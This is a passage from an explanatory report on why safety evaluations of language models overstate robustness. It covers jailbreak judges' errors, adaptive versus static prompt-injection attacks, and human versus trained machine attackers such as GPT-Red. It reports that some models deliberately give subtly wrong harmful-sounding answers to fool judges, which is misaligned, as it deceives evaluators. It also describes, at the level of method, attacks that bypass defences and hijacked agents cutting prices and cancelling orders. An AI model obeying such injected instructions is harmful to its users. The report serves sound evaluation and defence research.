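*A Coin Flip for Safety*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, casts doubt on both. Its researchers tested four open models (Gemma 3 1B, Gemma 27B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 32B) on 100 requests from HarmBench, both unaltered and with four automated attacks. The first attack was the search algorithm of Zou and colleagues, and the second was a version of it guided by a judge's scores. In the third, PAIR, a second language model repeatedly revises the request. The fourth, Best-of-N, tries up to 10,000 slightly altered copies of a request and keeps the answer that looks most harmful to a judge.

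A small model trained to imitate StrongREJECT's judge then scored the answers, and people labelled 6,642 of the answers it flagged as harmful. They rated each answer from 1 to 5 and counted 3 or more as harmful. As in HarmBench, they rated willingness rather than competence.

People considered 1,437 (22%) of the flagged answers harmful and 5,205 (78%) harmless, so the automatic judge was wrong about nearly four in five of the answers it had flagged. The preprint swaps the two percentages, but its counts add up to the right total. It also reports that the number of answers falls steadily from the lowest mark to the highest, which fits a mostly harmless set.

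The researchers next tested four other judges, including HarmBench's classifier and Llama Guard 3, on 2,746 of the answers, half of them harmful. On average, the judges were right only slightly more than half the time. HarmBench's classifier correctly judged about 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to plain requests and about 58% of Gemma 27B's. Moving the cut-off didn't help much. For Llama's answers, a judge called JailJudge scored a random harmful answer above a random harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack. Combining judges didn't solve the problem, because on several requests they agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong.

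One judge had already misclassified every harmless answer in the sample, and the sample included few of the plain refusals that judges easily classify correctly. This selection resembles adversarial filtering, with the judges as the models under test. The results therefore don't mean that judges guess at random in ordinary use.

Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, got much better results on answers chosen differently. One of Mu's two test sets has 330 answers by GPT-4o mini to eight kinds of attack, with no refusals. People had labelled 73 of them (22%) as successful attacks, the same share as in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. A judge that called everything harmless would be right 78% of the time. StrongREJECT's judge was right 93.0% of the time, and JADES, which splits each request into smaller questions and scores them separately, was right 95.2% of the time.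 The published rates imply that JADES flagged 77 answers, StrongREJECT's judge 80, and the weaker judge from a benchmark called JailbreakBench 85, so they would have reported attack success rates of 23% to 26% instead of 22%. Mu ran StrongREJECT's instructions on a larger model than *A Coin Flip for Safety* did, which may account for some of the difference.

Attacks that make many attempts are harder to score accurately, because a test usually counts a request as a failure if the judge flags any of the answers. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one safe answer in 1,000. If an attack collects 1,000 safe answers to a request, the judge will flag at least one 63% of the time, and with 10,000 answers it almost certainly will. An attack that uses the judge's scores to guide its search can exploit these errors more directly. The researchers therefore suggest counting a request as a failure only after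 the judge has flagged several answers to it.

They also corrected the attack success rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that people confirmed as harmful. Several rates fell considerably. In one comparison, the correction moved Best-of-N from the highest rate to the lowest.

This correction removes false alarms but doesn't account for harmful answers the judge missed. Multiplying the observed rate, a_obs, by precision, a · se / a_obs, gives a · se, which is below the true rate, a, whenever the judge misses any harmful answers. In the earlier example, the judge flagged 59 answers, of which 50 were harmful. Multiplying 5.9% by 50/59 gives 5%, so the corrected pass rate is 95%, further from the true 90% than the uncorrected 94.1%. People in the study labelled only flagged answers, so its data can't be used to estimate how much harm the first judge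 missed. The drop in attack success is good evidence that false alarms are common, but the corrected rates could be too low.

### Answers that are wrong on purpose

*Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues, 2026) found that some leading models respond to harmful requests with answers that sound dangerous but deliberately contain subtle mistakes, even when they could refuse. More capable models did this more convincingly. The answers fooled every judge tested that read only the model's output. Simple classifiers that read the model's internal activity detected the deception reliably, but outside testers usually don't have access to that activity in a company's model.

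Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, ran several judging methods on 154 of these answers, all using Gemini 3 Flash. The model counted 95.5% of the answers as successful attacks with StrongREJECT's instructions and 79.2% with JADES. A plain request for a verdict gave 57.8%, and adding a web search hardly changed this (57.1%). Their own method, which splits an answer into steps and checks each one against web sources, still gave 42.2%, but only 18.2% when they used GLM-5 instead. Nobody checked each of the 154 answers for mistakes. Wu and colleagues relied on the models' having chosen a dishonest option, so a few of the answers may be more accurate than intended.

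If an attack succeeds only when it produces usable help, these verdicts are false alarms and make the model look weaker than it is. Whether they are false alarms is less clear under HarmBench's rule, which considers only willingness, because the model only pretended to try. Wu and colleagues also accept that for some requests, such as those for the synthesis of a chemical weapon, anything other than a refusal should count as a failure.

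Developers may not be able to change a judge's standard of harm by rewriting its instructions. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) found that safety judges mostly kept applying their existing standards when given a different policy. Some of the disagreement between judges and people may therefore come from different standards of harm.

### Harm that judges miss

To measure missed harm, people have to label answers that the judge passed as well as those it flagged. Wu and colleagues compared judges with human labels on 262 answers from an existing set, just under 45% of which people had labelled harmful. A judge using StrongREJECT's instructions caught every harmful answer but also flagged enough harmless ones to raise the attack success rate to about 52%. A judge simply asked for a verdict caught 76% of the harmful answers and gave a rate of about 36%. JADES caught only 65%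 and gave about 32%. The pass rate for the same answers ranged from about 48% to 68%, depending only on the judge's method.

Mu ran JADES with a different model on the full set from which those 262 answers came, and it was the most accurate of six judges, at 92.3%. In Wu and colleagues' test, JADES was right only 81.3% of the time, even though they had left out the partly successful answers, which should have made the task easier. A judge's sensitivity and specificity therefore depend on the model that runs it, and a developer who corrects a score using values from another paper could make the score less accurate.

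Four further studies checked their own judges against people. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) compared a grader's verdicts with human labels on 5,000 answers. *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that take spoken requests, checked 500 answers. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), a study of how language and references to time affect safety, checked 270. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) checked a sample of 100 answers that its judge had flagged and 100 that it had passed.

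| Study | Missed harms | False alarms | Harmful according to the judge | Harmful according to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* | 76 | 233 | 6.1% | 2.9% |
| *SARSteer* | 3 | 43 | 45% | 37% |
| *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* | 26 | 10 | 66% | 72% |
| *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* | 13 | 1 | 50% (fixed by the sampling) | 56% |

In the last two studies, the judge made the models look more robust than they were. The judge in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* missed 26 of roughly 195 harmful answers, or 13%. The paper reports that it missed about one violation in ten, but 26 is 9.6% of all the answers checked, including the harmless ones.

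In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, 13 of the 100 answers that the judge had passed were harmful, though the paper describes its published rates of harm as mild underestimates. At that rate, a test with a reported pass rate of 95% would have a true pass rate of about 83%. A safer model would probably have a lower share of harmful answers among those passed, but when most answers pass, even a small share can outnumber the answers that the judge failed.

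The grader in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* missed more than half of the harmful answers but still made the models look weaker than they were. Only 146 of the 5,000 answers were harmful, so the safe answers it wrongly flagged outnumbered the harmful ones it missed. If its error rates stayed the same, the two kinds of error would cancel at a true attack success rate of about 8%, and above that rate the grader would make models look more robust than they are. If an attack succeeded half the time, for example, the grader would report a pass rate of 74% instead of 50%.

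Judge error therefore tends to lower the pass rate when nearly all the answers are safe, as they are when a well-trained model receives plain requests or weak attacks. It also tends to do so when an attack produces garbled or useless answers, or makes thousands of attempts and needs only one flagged answer to succeed. These effects have the most evidence, but this is partly because researchers have checked flagged answers far more often than passed ones.

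Judge error is more likely to raise the pass rate when an attack often succeeds and the harmful answers look respectable. Of the 76 harmful answers that the grader missed in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, 63 had an educational or explanatory framing, which fits the effect of style that Eiras and colleagues found. A judge is therefore more likely to miss an attack that produces fluent, useful help in a textbook tone than one that produces gibberish, even though the first is more dangerous.

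## Fixed attacks compared with attackers who adapt

Even a perfect judge can grade only the attacks in a test. Testers choose a static attack in advance and replay it unchanged against every model, as with the ready-made prompts that failed in GAO's tests. An adaptive attack, like the prompts that GAO's investigators improvised, changes in response to the model or defence being tested. Most research on this difference examines whether defences, such as filters or extra training, still work once the attacker reacts to them.

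### Why a published list of attacks wears out

AgentDojo, a benchmark from ETH Zurich, is the usual test for prompt injection. An AI agent (a model that can use tools such as email) does an ordinary task for a user and reads something that contains an instruction planted by an attacker. The attack succeeds if the agent carries it out. AgentDojo's built-in attacks are fixed texts written by people.

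Once such injection texts are public, developers can train a filter on them or adjust a defence until the texts stop working. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *AutoDojo* that a defence can then score well by reacting to superficial features of the texts instead of their malicious intent. An attacker who rewords the injection removes those features.

Large and varied collections of attacks also become less effective over time. A public competition, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), tested 13 leading models. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts and broke every model at least once, according to *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*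 (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that by autumn 2026, attacks replayed from the competition worked less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. Replaying old attacks can't show whether these models resist injections in general or only the ones people have already found.

Many studies go beyond a fixed list and run a generic attack algorithm, such as the one by Zou and colleagues, on a small computing budget. The algorithm adjusts its text to the model's responses, but nobody has adjusted the algorithm to the defence. If it finds no successful attack, the defence may be strong or the algorithm may be unsuitable. *RAISED* (2026), which introduces a new defence, reports this problem. For most combinations of model and defence, the algorithm's reward stayed at exactly zero, so it had no signal to show which attempts were closer to working. The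 paper states that a failed run "is not evidence of adaptive robustness" and claims robustness to static attacks only. Beyer and colleagues also list buggy attack toolboxes among the sources of error in safety evaluations.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, set a stricter standard for an adaptive attack. The attacker designs it after the defence is complete, knows how the defence works, and is restricted only by the threat model. If the developers then change the defence, they need a new attack. Athalye and colleagues also recommend trying many attacks and counting the most successful one for each item. If s(i, a) is 1 when the model behaves safely on item i under attack a, and 0 otherwise, the pass rate is

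(1/N) · Σᵢ minₐ s(i, a)

The pass rate against the single best attack, minₐ (1/N) · Σᵢ s(i, a), can be higher than the pass rate against all the attacks together. If two attacks each succeed on a different tenth of the items, the model passes 90% of the items against either attack alone, but only 80% against an attacker who has both.

### How image defences failed

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted in 2018 at ICLR, a leading conference. All nine were supposed to protect image classifiers from adversarial images, even when the attacker had full access to the classifier. Attacks on classifiers usually follow the gradient, which indicates the small changes to an image that would most increase the classifier's error. Seven of the defences made the gradient useless, sometimes by accident, so the usual attacks failed even though images that could fool the classifier still existed.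 Athalye and colleagues then adapted attacks to each of these seven defences and broke six completely and one partly.

In 2017 almost no new defences came with results from adaptive attacks, but by 2020 nearly all did. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still circumvented all 13 of the recent defences they chose, which they had selected before knowing the results. Developers had often reused an attack adapted to an earlier defence without considering how to change it for their own. One defence that was supposed to detect 71.4% of adversarial images detected none from an attack designed for it.

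The table shows some of the defences that were meant to keep classifications correct.

| Defence | Tested by | Published accuracy under attack | Accuracy under an adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random resizing and padding | Athalye and colleagues | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which cleans the image first | Athalye and colleagues | 46% | 9% |
| Thermometer encoding, a coarser coding of pixels | Athalye and colleagues | 50% | 0% |
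| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | Athalye and colleagues | 80% | 30% |
| k-Winners Take All with adversarial training | Tramèr and colleagues | 50.0% | 0.16% |

Adversarial training (training on adversarial examples) alone kept 47% accuracy in tests by Athalye and colleagues, who could not refute its developers' claims. Adding thermometer encoding appeared to raise accuracy to 80% in a weak test but actually lowered it to 30%.

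In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) combined four attacks that need no manual tuning into a standard test suite called AutoAttack. They ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, accuracy was lower than the papers had reported, and for 13 classifiers it was lower by more than 10%. AutoAttack runs a new search for each image and model, so developers can't simply train on a list of its outputs. But it is still a generic algorithm, which Croce and Hein offer only as a minimal test, and Tramèr and colleagues argue that no automatic procedure can replace an attack tailored to the defence. The public leaderboard *RobustBench* (2020) relies on AutoAttack but also accepts adaptive attacks from outside researchers, so that new defences don't become good only at resisting the suite.

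Adversarial training shows that a defence can hold up when attackers adapt to it. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), however, it scales poorly to large models, doesn't protect against other kinds of alteration and loses some accuracy on ordinary images.

### Twelve defences for language models

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argued that researchers working on language models had forgotten these lessons. The team, which included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences. These included adding instructions to the prompt, training the model on known attacks, filtering suspicious text, and using a check meant to be hidden from the attacker. The team attacked each defence with the method that seemed most likely to work and checked the successes by hand.

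The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues achieved rates above 90% against most of them. The rate for MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injections, rose from 2% to 96%, and Circuit Breakers, a training method against jailbreaks, failed on every HarmBench request. A filter called PIGuard did somewhat better, with an attack success rate of 71%. Against MELON, which depends on a hidden check, an automated search succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the defence and 95% with it.

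Three of the 12 defences only change the prompt, and two of them are meant to stop injections. Spotlighting marks which text to trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Nasr and colleagues report that static attacks had success rates as low as 1% against these two defences, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Their detailed results vary more. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the success rate of AgentDojo's static attack and the second is that of the adaptive search.

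| Model | No defence | Spotlighting | Prompt Sandwiching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% → 100% | 28% → 99% | 21% → 95% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% → 100% | 28% → 99% | 25% → 100% |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5% → 96% | 1% → 99% | 4% → 99% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% → 75% | 0% → 47% | 0% → 69% |

The 1% comes from MetaSecAlign, which already resisted the static attack without Spotlighting. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the static attack worked more than a quarter of the time despite Spotlighting, so even the static test would have shown the defence was weak there.

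GPT-5 Mini's pass rate was 100% under the static attack, with or without a defence, but between 25% and 53% under the adaptive one. Because the model scored 100% even without a defence, the static test couldn't show whether either defence helped. Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompt-level defences add no robustness, but on GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting cut the adaptive attack's success rate from 75% to 47%. Some of that difference could be chance, since the comparison covers only 80 scenarios with one search for each.

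Over 500 people also attacked some of the defences in a competition with $20,000 in prizes, and they beat every challenge. But most individual submissions failed. Fewer than 1% of those against GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting succeeded, so grading each submission separately would give a pass rate above 99%, as it did with ChatGPT's replies to GAO.

Other researchers have found similar gaps. According to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), Zhan and colleagues bypassed all eight injection defences they tested in 2025, with a success rate above 50% against each. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), fixed attacks rarely succeeded against PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign on a small Qwen model, but adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50.0% of the time. That study ran its adaptive attacks on 40 cases chosen for being vulnerable, so its adaptive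 rates probably overstate how often the attacks would work on the whole benchmark.

### Agent hijacking since January 2025

CAISI measured this gap on a commercial model before Nasr and colleagues did. For *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025), CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute attacked an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the models most resistant to AgentDojo's attacks. They wrote new injections using a random selection of AgentDojo's office tasks and tested them on the remaining office tasks. The strongest built-in attack succeeded 11% of the time and the strongest new one 81%. The new injections also worked in AgentDojo's travel, banking and messaging environments, which they were not designed for.

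Repetition also helped the attacker. For five injected tasks, from sending a harmless email to running a malicious program, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80% when the staff tried each attack 25 times. If every attempt had had a 57% chance of working, at least one of the 25 would almost always have worked, so some attacks probably hardly ever worked, however often the staff repeated them.

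Models have improved a great deal since then. In the later competition with 13 models, some were much harder to break than others. Attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on the weaker ones, but not the other way round. A fixed test made from attacks that broke the most robust models should therefore stay useful longer than one made from attacks that broke weak models.

Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind made the most recent measurement in November 2026. They used a language model to generate 100 scenarios and gave teams of AI agents up to 320 attempts at each. Each injection asked for a harmless action unrelated to the user's request. A successful attack therefore showed that the model would obey an outsider, though it might still have refused a harmful request. The table gives the share of scenarios in which the model resisted every attempt.

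| Model under attack | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacking, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 9% | 5% | 1% |

Gemini 4 Argon had a perfect score against the weaker attacker, which was already adaptive. Its pass rate fell to 87% when the attacker was a copy of itself, and to 66% when that attacker had about twice as many attempts. That is still progress, since most of the other models resisted almost none of the strongest attacks.

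Machines wrote both the scenarios and the attacks here, and the measured robustness was much lower than AgentDojo's hand-written texts would now show. Whether a person or a machine wrote the attack, a test with a fixed attack overstates robustness because the attack doesn't adapt.

The models in the table ran without the filters and other protections of a finished product. Kurakin and colleagues also attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash through Google's commercial service with those protections on, using 80 AgentDojo scenarios. A publicly available attack tool succeeded in two scenarios, and a version of their own attacker succeeded in six, leaving the model with a pass rate of 92.5%. That attacker used a weaker model and had only 25 attempts, and the injected instructions were to take harmful actions. The protections probably helped, but the two tests are too different to measure how much.

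### Whether the strongest attacker is the right standard

Most products may not face an attacker with hundreds of attempts and detailed feedback. In *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues object that attack success rates at a fixed number of queries don't account for the computation each attack needs, which can differ by orders of magnitude. We can't tell from such a rate whether an attack would be worth the computation.

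Ma and colleagues tested an attacker that used a much smaller search. It had six rounds to improve each injection and learned only how often the injection worked. Each injection also had to work for several different user requests. The success rate against PIGuard rose from 0% to 28.0% on GPT-4o mini, but only to 4.6% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. PIGuard thus stopped most of these attacks, although it failed against the larger search by Nasr and colleagues. However, PIGuard also cut the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed by a quarter to a half.

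The success of the adapted attacks also depended on the user's request. On GPT-4o mini, they got past PIGuard 17.3% of the time when the user had spelled out what to do, and 54.2% of the time when the user had told the agent to follow whatever a document said. Against some weak defences, the adapted attacks did worse than the static one because Ma and colleagues required every new injection to differ from existing attacks, whereas a real attacker could use both new and existing ones.

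Nasr and colleagues reply that they wanted to find out whether a defence works, which is a separate question from how hard it is to break. Security researchers have long assumed that the attacker knows the system's design and has enough computing power, since otherwise a good result may reflect a weak attacker. Nasr and colleagues accept defences that, like good encryption, would take an impractical amount of computation to break, but not those that a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can break in a day. Athalye and colleagues had made a similar point about images, arguing that a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second.

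This is a good standard for judging a developer's claim that a defence stops attacks. The attackers in the study also used fewer resources than the objection suggests. Where the search succeeded, the median number of attempts before the first success was between 13 and 110, depending on the model and defence. Attackers can also share what they find, and CAISI's results show that one successful text may work on many tasks. But the standard doesn't predict how often a defence will fail in ordinary use, where many attackers make little effort. Nasr and colleagues say that filters are useful against unsophisticated attacks.

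Most of the 12 defences came from academic research, but commercial systems have failed too. One of the 12, Model Armor, is a Google product, and the search got past it 90% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all with their default safety settings, revealed every secret that the testers had planted, two of them within ten rounds. The testers also tried nine defence set-ups with more than 20,000 adaptive attacks, and every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary software, which checked each reply before the user saw it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This was probably a favourable case for a filter, because software can search for a known secret much more reliably than for harmful advice.

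The results also depend on which defences are tested. Nasr and colleagues left out systems such as CaMeL, which plan an agent's actions before it reads any untrusted text, because their attacks would necessarily have failed in most scenarios. They note that such systems suit only some tasks. Ma and colleagues did test CaMeL and found it the most effective defence overall, but it also reduced the agent's usefulness the most on four of their five models. Progent, which restricts the tools an agent may use, reduced usefulness by at most seven percentage points and kept attack success at or below 11% for every type of request. The results of Nasr and colleagues therefore apply mainly to defences that need a model to recognise or resist an attack, and much less to those that limit what a hijacked agent can do.

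## Human attackers compared with machine attackers

Whether people or programs are better adaptive attackers matters for machine-generated tests because the obvious way to improve a weak test is to bring in human testers. In 2024, most of the evidence suggested that people were better, so a high pass rate against automated attacks was a poor guide to how well a model would resist a determined person. By 2026, OpenAI had trained a model that found more successful attacks than people did in the same scenarios.

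Early doubts about machine attackers concerned the variety of their attacks as well as their success rate. When OpenAI presented one of its earlier methods, it wrote that automated red-teamers often repeated known strategies or came up with new ones that didn't work.

### Experienced testers in 2024

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) compared human and machine attackers on 240 requests from HarmBench. Most of the team worked at Scale AI, a data company that also sells red teaming. They tested four defences, each built on Meta's small Llama 3 8B model. RR and CYGNET disrupt the model's internal processing when it starts to produce something harmful. LAT trains the model to behave safely even when someone disturbs its internal activity, and DERTA trains it to stop partway through a harmful answer and refuse.

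The team ran six automated attacks with their default settings. They also reported a combined result, which counts a request as a failure if any of the six worked.

Each human tester had up to 30 minutes per request in an ordinary chat window. If the tester achieved only part of the goal, a second tester started from scratch. A reviewer then checked each apparent success. If the reviewer rejected it, a third tester tried the request and a second reviewer checked the result. Finally, GPT-4o judged the successes the reviewers had approved and rejected between 6% and 12% of them, depending on the defence, so the human success rates are probably a little low. For the automated attacks, GPT-4o and one reviewer had to agree that an attack had succeeded.

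| Defence | Best single automated attack | Six automated attacks combined | People | Average time for a successful human attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 5.4% | 8.3% | 51.7% | 13.9 minutes |
| LAT | 5.8% | 10.0% | 75.4% | 17.3 minutes |
| DERTA | 35.0% | 68.3% | 87.9% | 12.6 minutes |
| CYGNET | 0% (developers' tests) | 0% (developers' tests) | 70.4% | 16.5 minutes |

LAT's pass rate was about 25% against these human testers, but a developer who had tested it only with the six automated attacks could have reported 90%.

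The ranking changed too. CYGNET looked stronger than RR against machines, but people broke it more often, on 70.4% of requests compared with 51.7%. This reversal depends on the 0% reported for CYGNET against automated attacks, which Li and colleagues took from its developers' paper. They didn't run those attacks themselves on CYGNET, which is proprietary, and they warn that the developers may have given the model different standing instructions. The team attacked the other three defences in both ways, and these finished in the same order each time, but the sizes of the gaps differed greatly. RR and LAT were less than two percentage points apart against machines and almost 24 apart against people.

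RR's better result came with a loss of usability. Testers reported that it produced gibberish when certain words came up, sometimes in reply to harmless questions about medicine, and that the conversation could not be recovered afterwards. One tester, speaking of all the defences, said that as a user they would look for an alternative.

### One message or a whole conversation

People could talk to the model for as many turns as they liked, while each automated attack had to succeed with a single message. This difference could account for most of the gap, because 91.6% of the successful human attacks on HarmBench requests took more than one turn. If the other 8.4% were spread evenly over the defences, people would have succeeded with a single message on only about 4% of requests against RR and 6% against LAT, both lower than the combined result for the automated attacks. These figures understate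 what people could do in one message, since testers had no reason to limit themselves to one. The study therefore can't separate human skill from the advantage of having more turns.

Li and colleagues make this point themselves and suggest restricting people to one turn in a future experiment. Their results are good evidence for the narrower claim that a pass rate measured with single messages overstates a model's robustness to people who use a chat window normally.

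Other differences between the human and automated attackers partly cancel out. Two of the automated attacks had access to the models' internals, but the human testers did not. The testers were highly experienced, and most had tested at least three leading models before release. An ordinary criminal would have less skill but could spend far longer than 30 minutes on the one request they cared about.

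The team also attacked a model whose developers had tried to erase its knowledge of dangerous biology. The testers had no technical background in biosecurity, so they had no time limit, and they spent 240 hours in total. They recovered answers to 11 more questions than the six automated attacks combined, a difference of 25.6 percentage points on a set of only 43 questions.

Scale AI published 537 of the successful conversations, containing 2,912 prompts, after removing the models' replies and the most sensitive material. The collection is useful for studying how people attack but awkward as a fixed test, because the later prompts in a conversation respond to one particular model's replies, and a new model may reply differently.

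The automated attacks of 2024 were also fairly weak. RR held off six of them on more than 90% of requests. A year later, Nasr and colleagues used an attacker model trained for the purpose to break the Circuit Breakers defence, which comes from the same research as RR, on every HarmBench request. The set-ups differed, but the defence clearly had weaknesses that an automated attack could find.

### The 2025 competition

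*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, by Mateusz Dziemian and colleagues, describes a competition that produced the largest recent body of human attacks on AI agents. Over three weeks in late 2025, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes. They made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times (3.2%). In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent did something harmful and its final reply to the user showed no sign of it, which is a stricter rule than AgentDojo's. But participants could read the conversation in advance and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages a real outsider usually wouldn't have.

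Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged over all attempts, including clumsy ones. But participants broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the competition's main rounds, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. The pass rate of Opus 4.5 is therefore 99.5% by attempt but 65% by scenario.

The success rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. Participants could try an attack, read the agent's response and submit the attempt for judging only if it looked promising. They submitted 67,634 of their attempts, and 12.8% of those succeeded, four times the rate for all attempts.

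An earlier month-long contest with 22 models, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, had a similar average success rate. Participants made 1.8 million attacks, of which over 60,000 (about 3.3%) succeeded. The organisers then built a benchmark from these attacks, and it achieved success rates near 100% on every agent they tested. The same people's attacks can therefore produce a pass rate of about 97% if all attempts are averaged, or close to zero if only the most effective ones are kept.

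In the 2025 competition, the 50 most active participants, about one in nine, accounted for roughly 88% of the activity. One participant wrote all 63 attacks in a family that worked, almost unchanged, in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The average attempt therefore doesn't reflect what either a typical participant or the best one could do.

Dziemian and colleagues reran some of the successful attacks on the same models, and many failed the second time. The competition's scale made it impractical to test every attack repeatedly, so some of the 8,648 successes were probably due to chance variation in the models' replies.

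### A model trained to attack

Machine attackers were improving by 2025. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) cites work by Kritz and colleagues in which the most capable language models attacked about as well as experienced human testers. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train an automated attacker against its browser agent, Atlas. In this method, a model tries many strategies and training reinforces those that succeed.

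The company went much further with GPT-Red, an attacker model announced in July 2026. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) explain in *GPT-Red* how they trained it against a varied group of defending models that were learning at the same time. In each round, the attacker receives a task that a defender is working on, a harmful goal and one place where it may insert text, such as an email or a search result. It can test drafts on the defender and revise them based on the results before submitting a final version. Automatic checks reject attacks that change anything a real outsider couldn't control. The attacker earns a reward if the defender carries out the harmful goal, and the defender earns one for resisting and finishing its original task.

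As the defenders improve, old attacks stop earning rewards and the attacker has to find new ones. In early experiments with only one defender, the attacker tended to settle on a narrow set of tricks, so the team used many defenders. GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5, and its training took about as much computation as the equivalent stage for OpenAI's recent commercial models.

OpenAI then had GPT-Red attack GPT-5.1 in an internal copy of the 2025 competition, whose scenarios and goals had not been part of GPT-Red's training. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for people, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026). GPT-5.5, which did not have the special training, did about as well as people when it had to write a single attack without testing it. It did clearly better when it could test its drafts, but still fell well short of GPT-Red.

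The 13% probably isn't the share of scenarios in which at least one person succeeded. Dziemian and colleagues published a selection of successful attacks, with at most nine for each pairing of model and scenario, and it includes 109 against GPT-5.1. People must therefore have broken GPT-5.1 in at least 13 of no more than 37 scenarios, which is at least 35%. OpenAI's figure may be an average over individual attacks, which is how Wallace and colleagues describe the comparison, or its internal copy may have differed from the original. GPT-Red's 84% is still well above 35%, but the gap is smaller than the one between 84% and 13%.

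GPT-Red's attacks also worked outside the competition. OpenAI's office had a vending machine run by an AI agent, and GPT-Red practised on a simulation of it before attacking the real one. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents too, and cancel another customer's order. In ten tests of stealing data from a coding agent, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 made similar progress on the easy ones, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red succeeded on harder ones.

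### When the human test gives the higher score

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 and then tested the new model on attacks from people and machines. The table shows the results for indirect prompt injection.

| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | How the test worked | Share resisted |
|---|---|---|
| People's attacks from the 2025 competition | Replayed unchanged | 100% |
| Machine-made attacks and tasks kept out of training | Fixed in advance, partly selected for strength | Just over 50% to 89%, depending on the set |
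| New attacks by GPT-Red in the competition's scenarios | Revised in response to GPT-5.6 | Over 96% of attempts |

The grader had recorded one successful human attack, but inspection showed this was a mistake. A developer who used only the human test set would have reported a perfect pass rate, even though the machine-made sets revealed many failures.

One likely reason is that people wrote the attacks in late 2025 against earlier models, and no one revised them for GPT-5.6. Dziemian and colleagues also gave OpenAI the attacks on its own models so that it could improve those models, although Wallace and colleagues list the human attacks among the material held out from training.

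The collection was also never very hard for the strongest models. Of the 2,679 attacks in the published selection, only 153 had originally broken GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.5. Far more had broken weaker models, and attacks that worked on weak models seldom worked on strong ones. When the organisers reran all the attacks, Opus 4.5 resisted 97.5% of them. If OpenAI used the same selection, a good model could have scored close to 100% from the start.

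The machine-made tests, by contrast, were selected to be hard. For one set, the team ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they had worked on another model, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. Other sets used types of task left out of GPT-5.6's robustness training, including all agentic coding. Wallace and colleagues add that some test items have ambiguous or wrong labels, so a perfect score may be impossible for any model. The gap between 100% and 50% therefore reflects the age of one test and the deliberate difficulty of the other, and doesn't show how much better machines are at attacking.

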